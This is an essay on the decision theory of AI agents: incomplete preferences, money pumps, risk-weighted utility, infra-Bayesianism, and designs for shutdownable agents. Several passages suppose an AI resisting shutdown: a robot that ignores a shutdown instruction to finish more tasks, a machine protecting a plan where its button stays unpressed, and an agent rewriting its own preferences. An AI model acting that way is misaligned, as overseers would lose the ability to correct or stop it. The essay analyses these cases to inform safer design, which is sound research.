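| Way of choosing | If the agent knows the tree | If chance events also occur |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Avoids every sure loss and missed sure gain | Stays consistent with its earlier plans if no event's probability depends on what it plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | Avoids every sure loss and missed sure gain | Stays consistent without that restriction |
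| Resolute | Avoids them by construction | Avoids them by construction |

Even a myopic agent that uses only strong maximality is safe from forcing money pumps when there is no uncertainty, though it may still be exploited by non-forcing ones.

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which requires predicting what it will do at each later choice. If it has a preferential gap between the options, its preferences don't determine that prediction. Rabinowicz's procedure solves the problem separately for each option the agent might pick, then compares the solutions. Petersen proves that this procedure can still lead to a needless loss if the agent uses ordinary strong maximality, but not if it uses his dynamic version.

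The results for chance events assume that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree. Petersen also assumes precise beliefs, so the agent assigns each event a single probability. The restriction on naive agents matters when, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and arranges the payoffs accordingly. Naive agents with complete preferences need the same restriction, so it doesn't count against preferential gaps.

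### Committees with vetoes

Some years earlier, Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences in a different way in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He imagined an agent that likes both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza better than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. We can think of this agent as a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, and either can veto a trade. If we give each pizza one score per member, plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1), and both toppings is (1, 1). The committee accepts a trade only if neither score falls, so nobody can make it pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it began.

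Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences have no cycles. The smallest such committee has as many members as the ranking's "order dimension", which is two for the pizzas. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

Committees can also represent preferences that depend on the past. In Wentworth's example, a traveler prefers New York to Boston if he came from Washington, but Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by treating New York-from-Washington and New York-from-Philadelphia as different states. But the traveler can't trade one of these states for the other, so he has no preference between them and his ranking is still incomplete. Wentworth left open whether his result would extend to choices under uncertainty.

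For Wentworth, a missing preference means that the agent keeps what it has, whereas Thornley and Petersen allow it to choose either option. A committee that follows Wentworth's rule can miss a sure gain. Suppose it holds A and can first swap A for B plus a dollar, then swap that for A plus two dollars. The committee has no preference between the two options in either swap, so one member or the other vetoes each swap, and the committee is left with A. Petersen's rule forbids this, because keeping A is worse than a plan that ends with A plus two dollars.

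### The contract argument

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argued against Wentworth's earlier committee model. They claimed that the members would do better to make a contract in advance, and that the contract would complete the committee's preferences.

To illustrate the argument, suppose a two-person committee is ordering pizza for a party. One member judges an order only by its number of pepperoni slices, and the other only by its number of mushroom slices. Tomorrow the restaurant will toss a fair coin and offer one swap if it lands heads and another if it lands tails.

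| | Pepperoni slices | Mushroom slices |
|---|---|---|
| Swap offered on heads | +4 | −2 |
| Swap offered on tails | −2 | +4 |
| Average result of accepting either swap | +1 | +1 |

If both members keep their vetoes, one blocks the first swap, the other blocks the second, and the order stays as it is. If they agree tonight to accept whichever swap the coin picks, each can expect ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1 extra slice. Both prefer this agreement, but it has to be binding because one of them will want to withdraw as soon as the coin lands.

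The best contracts also use a consistent rate of exchange. Suppose the committee would give up 3 mushroom slices for 2 pepperoni if a coin lands heads, but would refuse to give up 2 mushroom slices for 4 pepperoni if it lands tails. On average, this policy gains 1 pepperoni slice and loses 1.5 mushroom slices. Refusing the first swap and accepting the second would gain an average of 2 pepperoni slices and lose only 1 mushroom slice, which both members prefer. With enough different swaps available, any policy that can't be improved for both members trades the toppings at a single rate. A committee with a single rate maximizes a weighted sum of slices, so it has a utility function. The reasoning resembles Wald's theorem, with members in place of states of the world.

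The argument applies to a single agent as well as to a committee. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences might notice that it is turning down individual swaps it would gladly accept as a package, and commit itself in the same way.

Petersen replied that Wentworth and Lorell had implicitly assumed a way of choosing that leaves an agent open to missed gains. In the party example, the committee has four plans: refuse both swaps, accept both, accept only the one on heads, or accept only the one on tails. Their average results, with pepperoni first, are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Petersen's rule excludes refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better. If the committee's gaps are wide enough, it has no preference among the other three plans, and the rule allows any of them. So the committee can avoid the needless loss without adopting a particular rate of exchange.

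Still, each of these three plans is consistent with some exchange rate between pepperoni and mushroom. Accepting both swaps makes sense if a pepperoni slice is worth between half a mushroom slice and two. Accepting only the swap on heads makes sense if a pepperoni slice is worth more than two mushroom slices, and accepting only the swap on tails if it is worth less than half of one. Once the committee has chosen a plan, an observer can describe the committee as a utility maximizer. The remaining dispute is about what follows from this.

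### Trammelling

If an agent has to keep avoiding options worse than ones it has refused, its free choices might gradually disappear. Petersen defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. He and Eric Chen argue that this doesn't happen to an agent that knows its decision tree, or has beliefs about how the tree might turn out. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. Both plans were permissible when it chose, and it is now carrying out one of them.

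Wentworth was not persuaded. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the beginning and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling still happens, but all at once. He cared about this because of the shutdown problem, where a preferential gap is meant to stop a machine from spending resources to control its own shutdown button. If the machine settles on a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then protects that plan, the fact that another plan was once permissible doesn't help us.

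Petersen answered that one sequence of choices doesn't tell us what an agent would do in another. Suppose the woman wins two holidays and values each independently of the other. She first picks either a Lisbon trip or an upgraded Oslo trip, then either an upgraded Lisbon trip or an Oslo trip. She would never pick the two ordinary trips, because she could have had both upgraded ones. The other three combinations are all permissible. If a utility function made them equally good, we would have

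L + L⁺ = O⁺ + L⁺ = O⁺ + O,

where L and O are the utilities of the ordinary trips and L⁺ and O⁺ those of the upgraded ones. The first equation gives L = O⁺ and the second gives L⁺ = O. But L⁺ is greater than L, and O⁺ is greater than O, so O would have to be greater than itself. If she sometimes ends up with each of the three combinations, no single utility function predicts her choices.

A commenter pointed out that complete preferences can still explain any one of her choices afterwards. Both sides are right about the behavior, because an agent that follows Petersen's rule is unpredictable before it settles on a plan and looks like a utility maximizer afterwards, much like the agent that rolls a die to pick a utility function before each game. How much this helps critics of the coherence argument depends on what they want to predict. A single utility function can't be used to predict the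 agent's goals in advance, but the arbitrary choice of goal gives little comfort to someone who fears that a powerful system will pursue any goal ruthlessly.

Petersen agreed that permissible alternatives alone do not make an agent willing to shut down. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences and adds further conditions on how they choose between lotteries.

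Trammelling is harder to avoid when the agent meets options it did not foresee. Suppose the woman turns down the better-paid Lisbon contract for Oslo and believes the matter is closed. The Lisbon firm then offers her the contract without the extra ten euros. To avoid ending up with less than she could have had, she must stay in Oslo, although she has no preference between the two jobs. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, but proves limits on how far it can go. If a decision tree grows without adding new outcomes, choices that were arbitrary remain arbitrary. If new outcomes appear, the agent stays free to choose among options it can't compare, provided that no outcome it has preferences about is better than any of them.

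He gets a stronger result by sorting outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. The best outcomes of the different classes can never trammel each other, so there are always at least as many freely chosen options as there are classes. These proofs do not cover chance events.

The sorting works only if comparability is transitive, and for many ordinary gaps it isn't. Wentworth's agent can compare pepperoni with plain cheese, and plain cheese with mushroom, but not pepperoni with mushroom. The woman would surely take the Lisbon job over the Oslo one if it paid a million euros more, so the two jobs don't fall into separate classes. The theorem suits an agent designed so that no improvement, however large, lets it compare outcomes across a gap. It offers much less reassurance about gaps that come from having several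 goals and no settled way to trade them off.

Wentworth also suspected that counterexamples based on small decision trees leave out most of the trades an agent might meet in the real world. Petersen replied that his results hold for trees of any size. But an agent in a larger world can still face more offers it did not foresee, and every good offer it refuses rules out some later ones.

### The cost under risk

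Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when an agent doesn't know what its choices will lead to. The philosopher Caspar Hare found a case in which two attractive principles conflict. Suppose the woman can choose between two gambles, and a fair coin toss determines which job she gets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Lisbon | Oslo |
| Sweetened gamble | Oslo plus €10 | Lisbon plus €10 |

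The sweetened gamble gives her the same chances of the same jobs with better pay, so it seems she should prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, she won't prefer the job she gets from the sweetened gamble to the one the plain gamble would have given her. Bales and colleagues hold that she may therefore take either gamble. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any action whose result is not worse than the alternatives' results in every possible state of the world.

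Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to prefer the sweetened gamble. They begin with outcomes that she can compare in every respect, such as eating an apple and eating poison. If a coin toss will give her one or the other, she shouldn't care which side of the coin brings the apple. The same goes for an orange and poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
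|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one before only in exchanging poison with one of the fruits, so she is indifferent between them all. The first and last differ only in exchanging the apple and the orange. The sure-thing principle lets us ignore a state in which two gambles have the same result, so she also shouldn't care which side of a coin brings the apple and which brings the orange, even if she can't compare the fruits. In the same way, she can exchange heads and tails in the plain gamble between jobs without loss. After this exchange, the sweetened gamble is better than the plain one however the coin lands.

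*Of marbles and matchsticks*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, describes a conflict that doesn't depend on which side of the coin brings which prize. Mira loves both marbles and matchsticks but often can't trade one off against the other. She values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last, and neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. In the Hard Game, she gains 4 matchsticks and loses 2 marbles if a coin lands heads, and loses 2 matchsticks and gains 4 marbles if it lands tails. Under Lederman's Negative Dominance principle, an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Mira doesn't prefer either result of the game to what she has, so the principle implies that she shouldn't prefer to play.

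A version of the independence axiom that covers indifference as well as strict preference leads to the opposite conclusion. Here, (4, −2) means gaining 4 matchsticks and losing 2 marbles.

1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing 4 matchsticks. The same is true of 4 marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die with the results (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
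3. If we improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4), she must prefer the improved die roll to what she has.
4. Two of its results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks. An even chance of either is worth the same to her as their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth the same as (4, −2).
5. By independence, the improved die roll is worth exactly as much to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

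Mira therefore can't satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the two principles conflict even under much weaker assumptions about how she values marbles, matchsticks and risk.

If we replace the matchsticks and marbles with pepperoni and mushroom pizza, the Hard Game is the contract that Wentworth and Lorell's committee would sign. The contract argument therefore depends on how an agent with gaps in its preferences handles risk. If the agent satisfies independence, it prefers the contract to refusing every swap. If it follows Negative Dominance instead, it has no reason to prefer the contract, because it doesn't prefer either swap to what it already has.

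An agent can satisfy independence by using a set of utility functions and preferring one gamble to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. Under this rule, Mira prefers the Hard Game because each of her functions gives it a higher expected utility than keeping what she has. Lederman finds this preference hard to explain, because she would be stuck if offered a direct choice between the two prizes and her present holdings, yet she would happily let a coin choose one of the prizes for her.

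Francis and Gustafsson think such preferences make perfect sense. In their example, a new employee can choose between a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation and an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed package beats its average in both respects. Someone who values money and vacation linearly could reasonably prefer the fixed package to the gamble, even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. They think Negative Dominance puts too much weight on whether one outcome is better than another overall, and too little on the considerations for and against each.

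Alternatively, an agent can keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that a consistent theory of this kind exists. The theory gives the same verdict as Francis and Gustafsson on the sweetened gamble, so their argument from the apple, the orange and the poison doesn't refute it. But an agent that refused the Hard Game each time in a hundred rounds would forgo, on average, a hundred marbles and a hundred matchsticks. Mira would prefer many of the possible totals to what she has, so the agent could avoid this loss by treating all hundred rounds as one gamble, but its choices would then depend on how it grouped its decisions.

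Both responses show that an agent with preferential gaps must give up some principle of choice under risk that seems reasonable. If it gives up independence, it violates a second axiom, and that violation also needs a defense. Neither response shows that the agent must follow a dominated strategy. Lederman has doubts about both responses and considers the possibility that rational preferences must be complete.

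### How far the formal counterexample gets

An agent that follows Petersen's rule passes the first and fifth tests of escape. It violates completeness over a list of outcomes that we can fix in advance. The agent's choices can depend on offers it has refused, but the list doesn't include "Oslo after turning down Lisbon" as a separate outcome from Oslo.

The agent also avoids dominated strategies, as long as it knows the decision tree or has suitable beliefs about it. It can still lose when it meets new options, but so can an expected utility maximizer that makes the same mistaken predictions.

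No theorem shows that the agent is competent. An agent with no strict preferences would satisfy both Thornley's rule and Petersen's whatever it did. A useful agent needs definite preferences about its task, with gaps in its preferences only elsewhere. In some jobs, those gaps might even make it more useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers an AI that helps a person with competing goals. If we force the person to rank options she can't compare, she may look less rational than she is, and the AI may draw the wrong conclusion.

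Neither kind of agent clearly needs less computation. Petersen's agent has to compare whole plans and keep track of the options it passed up. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable method yields choices that satisfy the rationality axioms, so an agent with complete preferences must often approximate too. One critic argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, we could build one with complete preferences that is about as powerful and often simpler. If so, developers might have little reason to choose the incomplete agent, even though it would still be possible to build.

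Keeping its preferences over time is the hardest test for this agent. Petersen's rule gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, since by its own standards it already loses nothing, but also no reason to keep them. If the agent rewrote itself to maximize a utility function that fits its existing preferences, it could still reach an undominated result, so the rule would normally permit the change. A designer who wants the gaps to last has to give the agent a separate reason to preserve them or prevent it from rewriting itself.

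## Agents that break the independence or continuity axiom

An agent can rank every pair of lotteries and still not maximize expected utility, because completeness and transitivity put no limits on how it treats risk. Those limits come from independence and continuity. Decision theorists have designed agents that violate each of these axioms, and some AI safety researchers want to build on those designs.

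### Caring about risk itself

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate independence. Each row of the table is a lottery, and each column is a chance event.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, likelier prize | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
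| Second choice, bigger prize | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. Within each choice, the two options have the same result in the last column, so by independence that column shouldn't matter. Without that column, the two choices are identical. No utility function fits both of these preferences, because preferring the safe option requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring the bigger prize requires the opposite.

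The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks these people are reasonable. They want to avoid any risk of losing a sure million, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they may as well try for more. In Buchak (2017), *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, she summarizes a theory in which an agent has a utility function u, probabilities, and a risk function r. If a lottery's outcomes, from worst to best, are x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

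REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less than their probability, and the agent values a lottery as if it would get the worse of two independent tries.

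Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with possible utilities of 1, 4, 6 and 7, whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected utility maximizer takes it. An agent with the risk function r(p) = p² values the start-up at 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10, so it keeps the stable job.

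The same risk function produces Allais's pattern if the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 1.3.

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 1.02 | 0.99² + 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.983 |
| Likelier prize | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Bigger prize | 0.13 | 0.1² × 1.3 = 0.0130 |

With this risk function, the pattern appears whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million, so it doesn't depend on precisely chosen utilities. Buchak also proved a representation theorem for her theory, with axioms strictly weaker than those for expected utility.

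A review of Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists the possible responses to the Allais paradox. We can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the choices so that the theory fits, for example by counting "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing".

### Paying to keep a million

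Gustafsson describes a two-step money pump against agents that violate independence, and we can apply it to the agent in the table. The agent starts with $1 million.

1. It can pay a small fee to keep the rest of the money and end the matter.
2. If it refuses, there is an 11% chance that it will be able to swap the million for a gamble, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing.

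If the agent gets the second offer, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.3 = 1.07 to it and the million is worth 1, so it swaps. Viewed from the start, refusing to pay the fee therefore gives the agent a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of keeping the million and a 1% chance of nothing. This is Allais's risky option, which is worth 0.983 to the agent. If the fee costs 0.01 in utility, paying it leaves the agent with 0.99. A sophisticated agent foresees the swap and pays the fee, although it could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

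A resolute agent plans to refuse both offers, sticks to that plan, and keeps the million. If the second offer comes, though, it has to turn down something it prefers.

This pump needs neither completeness nor transitivity, because the agent's preference between the million and the gamble reverses when we mix in an 89% chance of a million. Gustafsson needs those axioms only for agents that become indifferent instead of reversing their preference. For agents with no preference between the million and the gamble, he has another pump, in which a coin toss decides which of Allais's two choices the agent faces.

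Not every threatened loss calls for resoluteness. Buchak (2017), *Replies to Commentators*, discusses a case from the philosopher James Joyce. Jacob values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 with probability 0.3. Another will give him 50 cents if he agrees to pay $1 in the same event. Considered separately, the ticket is worth only 9 cents to Jacob, and he would want 51 cents to accept the second offer. If he refuses both, he misses a certain gain of 40 cents.

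Buchak answers that Jacob should compare whole plans. Either deal alone is worth minus 1 cent, refusing both is worth 0, and accepting both is worth 40 cents, so he accepts both. Once he has the ticket, he prefers to accept the second deal too, so foresight is enough for him to follow the plan. If Jacob doesn't know that the second bookmaker is coming, he may still miss the 40 cents. Buchak thinks this would not be irrational, because he would not be turning down money he could see a way to get.

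Comparing whole plans makes the agent's calculations harder. An expected utility maximizer can calculate the value of a smaller gamble once and use that number wherever the gamble appears. Buchak accepts that her agents can't, because how much a gamble adds depends on the larger gamble it belongs to. They have to trace every choice to its final outcomes. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg based an objection on this, arguing that money is itself a gamble on how one's life will go. They treated each of Allais's three prizes as a bell curve of possible utilities, centered on 0, 1 and 2. If the curves had a spread of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produced Allais's pattern. Buchak replied that lopsided curves would be more realistic, because a million dollars mainly makes the bad outcomes less likely, and that the pattern then appears for a wider range of spreads. She also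 thinks people in the experiment take the prizes at face value. For a machine, the difficulty of the calculation matters more than whether the theory fits Allais's subjects. Many planning methods store one value for each situation, and an agent of Buchak's kind can't rely on those stored values.

Planning ahead also makes the agent's unusual attitude to risk harder to detect. Suppose its utility is linear in money and it can bet on a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. With r(p) = p², a single toss is worth −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −$0.25, so it refuses. A hundred tosses win $50 on average, and the agent values them as a package at the average of the worse of two independent totals, about $41.50, so it accepts. Defenders of expected utility can therefore reply that a system making many small, independent decisions under one plan will act almost exactly as the theory predicts. The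 difference remains for large gambles and for many small ones that depend on the same event.

An agent of Buchak's kind can thus violate independence over fixed sums of money and still avoid needless losses, if it knows its decision tree and is resolute where foresight isn't enough. A sophisticated agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to become resolute, because it would save the fee. It would have no such reason to adopt r(p) = p while keeping its existing utilities, because it would then swap the million for the gamble, a prospect it currently ranks below paying the fee.

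### Planning for the worst case

Allais's lotteries have known probabilities, but Daniel Ellsberg found a similar pattern when people don't know the probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow also wins, so no single probability for black explains both choices.

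In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a theory that allows this pattern. Their agent has a set of probability functions instead of one. It calculates each option's expected utility under every function in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent therefore prefers a bet on red, which wins with probability 1/3, to a bet on black, which might have no chance of winning. It also prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow", which might win with a probability of only 1/3.

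This caution can lead to a needless loss when the agent faces more than one decision. Suppose the world is in one of two states and the agent faces two problems, learning nothing between them. In the first it can choose (4, 0) or (0, 4), where the numbers are its payoffs in the two states. In the second it can choose (6, 0) or (0, 2). It can also randomize, and its payoffs from the two problems add up. The agent considers every prior possible, so it tries to make its lower payoff as high as it can.

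| | Problem one | Problem two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved separately | Choose each option with probability 1/2: (2, 2) | Choose (6, 0) with probability 1/4: (1.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Solved as one plan | Always choose (0, 4) | Choose (6, 0) with probability 3/4: (4.5, 0.5) | (4.5, 4.5) |

If the agent solves the problems separately, it gets 3.5 in either state. Choosing (0, 4) and then (6, 0) would give it (6, 4), which is better in both states. The agent therefore follows a dominated strategy even when no one is trying to exploit it.

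The agent went wrong by acting on different priors for the same fact in the two problems. Randomizing in problem one is best only if the first state has probability 1/2, since otherwise one of the options has a higher expected payoff. Randomizing in problem two is best only if that probability is 1/4.

When the agent solves both problems as one plan, it gets (4.5, 4.5), and nothing dominates this result. The four plans without randomization have totals of (10, 0), (4, 2), (6, 4) and (0, 6). If the first state has probability 1/4, their expected payoffs are 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. No mixture of these plans can average more than 4.5, so no plan can do better than (4.5, 4.5) in one state without doing worse in the other. Wald's complete class theorem guarantees that some such prior exists.

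Planning all its choices together therefore avoids the loss, but it makes the agent look like an expected utility maximizer with a prior of 1/4. Defenders of the coherence argument can go further and treat the agent's entire life as one problem, so that a single prior would fit everything it does.

However, that prior depends on the problem and isn't one of the agent's fixed beliefs. Suppose a developer tests one copy of a system on problem one alone and another copy on both problems. The first copy randomizes equally between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the second always takes (0, 4). A developer who inferred a prior of 1/2 from the first copy would mispredict the second. Each copy can be represented as an expected utility maximizer, but the developer can't use the representation from one test to predict behavior in the other.

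### A worst-case design for AI

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has developed worst-case choice into a theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Kosoy, starts from the problem that the world is more complicated than any agent inside it. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its probability over hypotheses that each describe the environment completely. If it can only use hypotheses that are simple enough to compute, the true one isn't among them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the environment, such as "every other bit is a 0". The agent assumes that an adversary called Murphy fills in the rest in the worst way, so it can prove a lower limit on how well it will do whenever the partial hypothesis is true.

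Such an agent needs a way to learn without abandoning its plans. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

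If the coin lands tails, the agent should clearly say "tails", because this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. Now suppose the coin has landed heads, which was equally likely in both environments. Saying "heads" earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and so does saying "tails", so the agent seems to have no reason to prefer either. It had a reason before the toss, when it would also have counted what it earns on average if the coin lands tails. That amount is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and it is the first term in each sum below.

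| Plan for heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails". Diffractor and Vanessa's update rule keeps the agent to this plan by storing, for each environment, the value the agent would have received if events had gone differently. The agent therefore makes the same choice after seeing the coin as it would have planned beforehand. Like Thornley's rule about refused offers, this update rule violates decision-tree separability.

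An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore violate independence and avoid dominated strategies, and it has no reason to rewrite itself to protect its plan. A version of the complete class theorem also holds in the infra-Bayesian setting. It is less certain whether such an agent would be competent. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes an algorithm for choosing the best policy over a limited number of steps. It also shows how an agent can ignore some details of its environment and still have a guarantee about its performance. These are mathematical results about idealized learners, and they don't show that a system trained with current methods would choose this way.

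Defenders of expected utility can object that preparing for the worst is wasteful when no adversary is choosing the environment. An agent with a reasonable prior would accept many good risks that a worst-case agent refuses. How many it refuses depends on which probability functions are in its set. An agent with only one function maximizes expected utility, while an agent with every possible function may be too cautious to be useful. Supporters of worst-case agents can answer that the ordinary Bayesian agent is not safe either. In a thought experiment from Gelb's series, a bookmaker makes Bayesian agents lose money because they are wrongly certain that the world is simple enough for them to compute.

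### Values with absolute priority

In Gustafsson's example, a person violates continuity by preferring two candy bars to one but refusing any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump against preferences that violate continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will still pay a penny as the risk shrinks toward zero. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. Gustafsson still considers such payments irrational, though he concedes that the principle behind this judgment may be less plausible than the one against paying for what you could keep for free. He also accepts that infinite differences in value, if reasonable at all, might justify the payments.

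Gustafsson describes a rule called Stochastic Leximin. An agent that follows it prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst outcome only to break a tie. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. They violate continuity, but no money pump, or series of trades that leads to a sure loss, can exploit the agent. This contradicts the coherence argument's premise that an agent that violates any of the axioms can be exploited.

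Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, reaches a related design by replacing the risk function in Buchak's theory with one that has no upper limit, such as −log(1 − p). This gives the worst outcome infinite weight, so the agent won't accept a lower minimum in exchange for any chance of a better prize, which violates continuity. But the other outcomes still have positive weight, so the agent prefers a lottery with equally likely payoffs of 2 and 9 to one with equally likely payoffs of 2 and 5, while an agent that looks only at the worst case is indifferent between them.

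Bales doubts that advanced AI would need to avoid making these fixed payments. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay to avoid even a tiny risk of it. A swindler who promised infinite value in return for £100 would still have trouble getting the money, because the system would consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

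Some researchers want AI systems to violate continuity. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon consider a robot that should shut down when its user tells it to, stay on when its user wants it on, and otherwise do its tasks well. The obvious design adds a bonus for obeying to the robot's utility. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 10. If ignoring a shutdown instruction lets the robot complete eleven more tasks worth 10 each, it gains 110 and loses 100, so it ignores the instruction. A larger finite bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, an obedient robot has no reason to prefer doing a task well to doing it badly, because infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 1.

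Benavoli and his coauthors therefore give the robot two utilities in a fixed order. The first is 1 if it obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. The robot compares options by the first utility and uses the second only to break ties. Such utilities are called lexicographic because a dictionary sorts words the same way, by their first letter and then by the next. No number of tasks can outweigh disobedience, but the robot still prefers doing a task well to doing it badly.

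This robot violates continuity over outcomes that we can list in advance, and it has no reason to replace its priorities with a single utility function. But defenders of expected utility can reply that it barely escapes the coherence arguments, because it still maximizes expected utility, using two utilities in order. If its options rarely tie on the first utility, it in effect maximizes that one alone. Ties are common in the paper's model because the robot chooses directly whether to obey, and every obedient option scores the same on the first utility. Outside the model, almost anything a robot does might slightly change the chance that it will receive or carry out a later instruction. It would then sacrifice any amount of useful work to raise its chance of obeying by one in a billion.

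Benavoli and his coauthors acknowledge this problem for vaguer priorities. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave open how to implement such priorities.

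A designer might tell the robot to ignore any difference in risk smaller than one in a million. The robot would then accept a slightly riskier route to save a minute, then an even riskier one to save another minute, and so on. After enough steps, the added risk would be large enough to count, and the robot would prefer the route it started with. Its preferences would be circular, like those of Mr. S., and open to the same money pumps.

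## Agents trained to have incomplete preferences

The agents that Petersen, Buchak and Kosoy describe are theoretical. Elliott Thornley and several collaborators have trained small agents to have a preferential gap, which they chose because it matters for safety.

### No stake in when a run ends

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, want an agent that does its task well but doesn't care about when someone shuts it down. They propose a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

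A factory system of this kind would rather make eleven widgets in two hours than ten in two hours, but it has no preference between either option and making ten widgets in one hour. This is a preferential gap, because adding a widget to the two-hour option doesn't make the system prefer it to the one-hour option.

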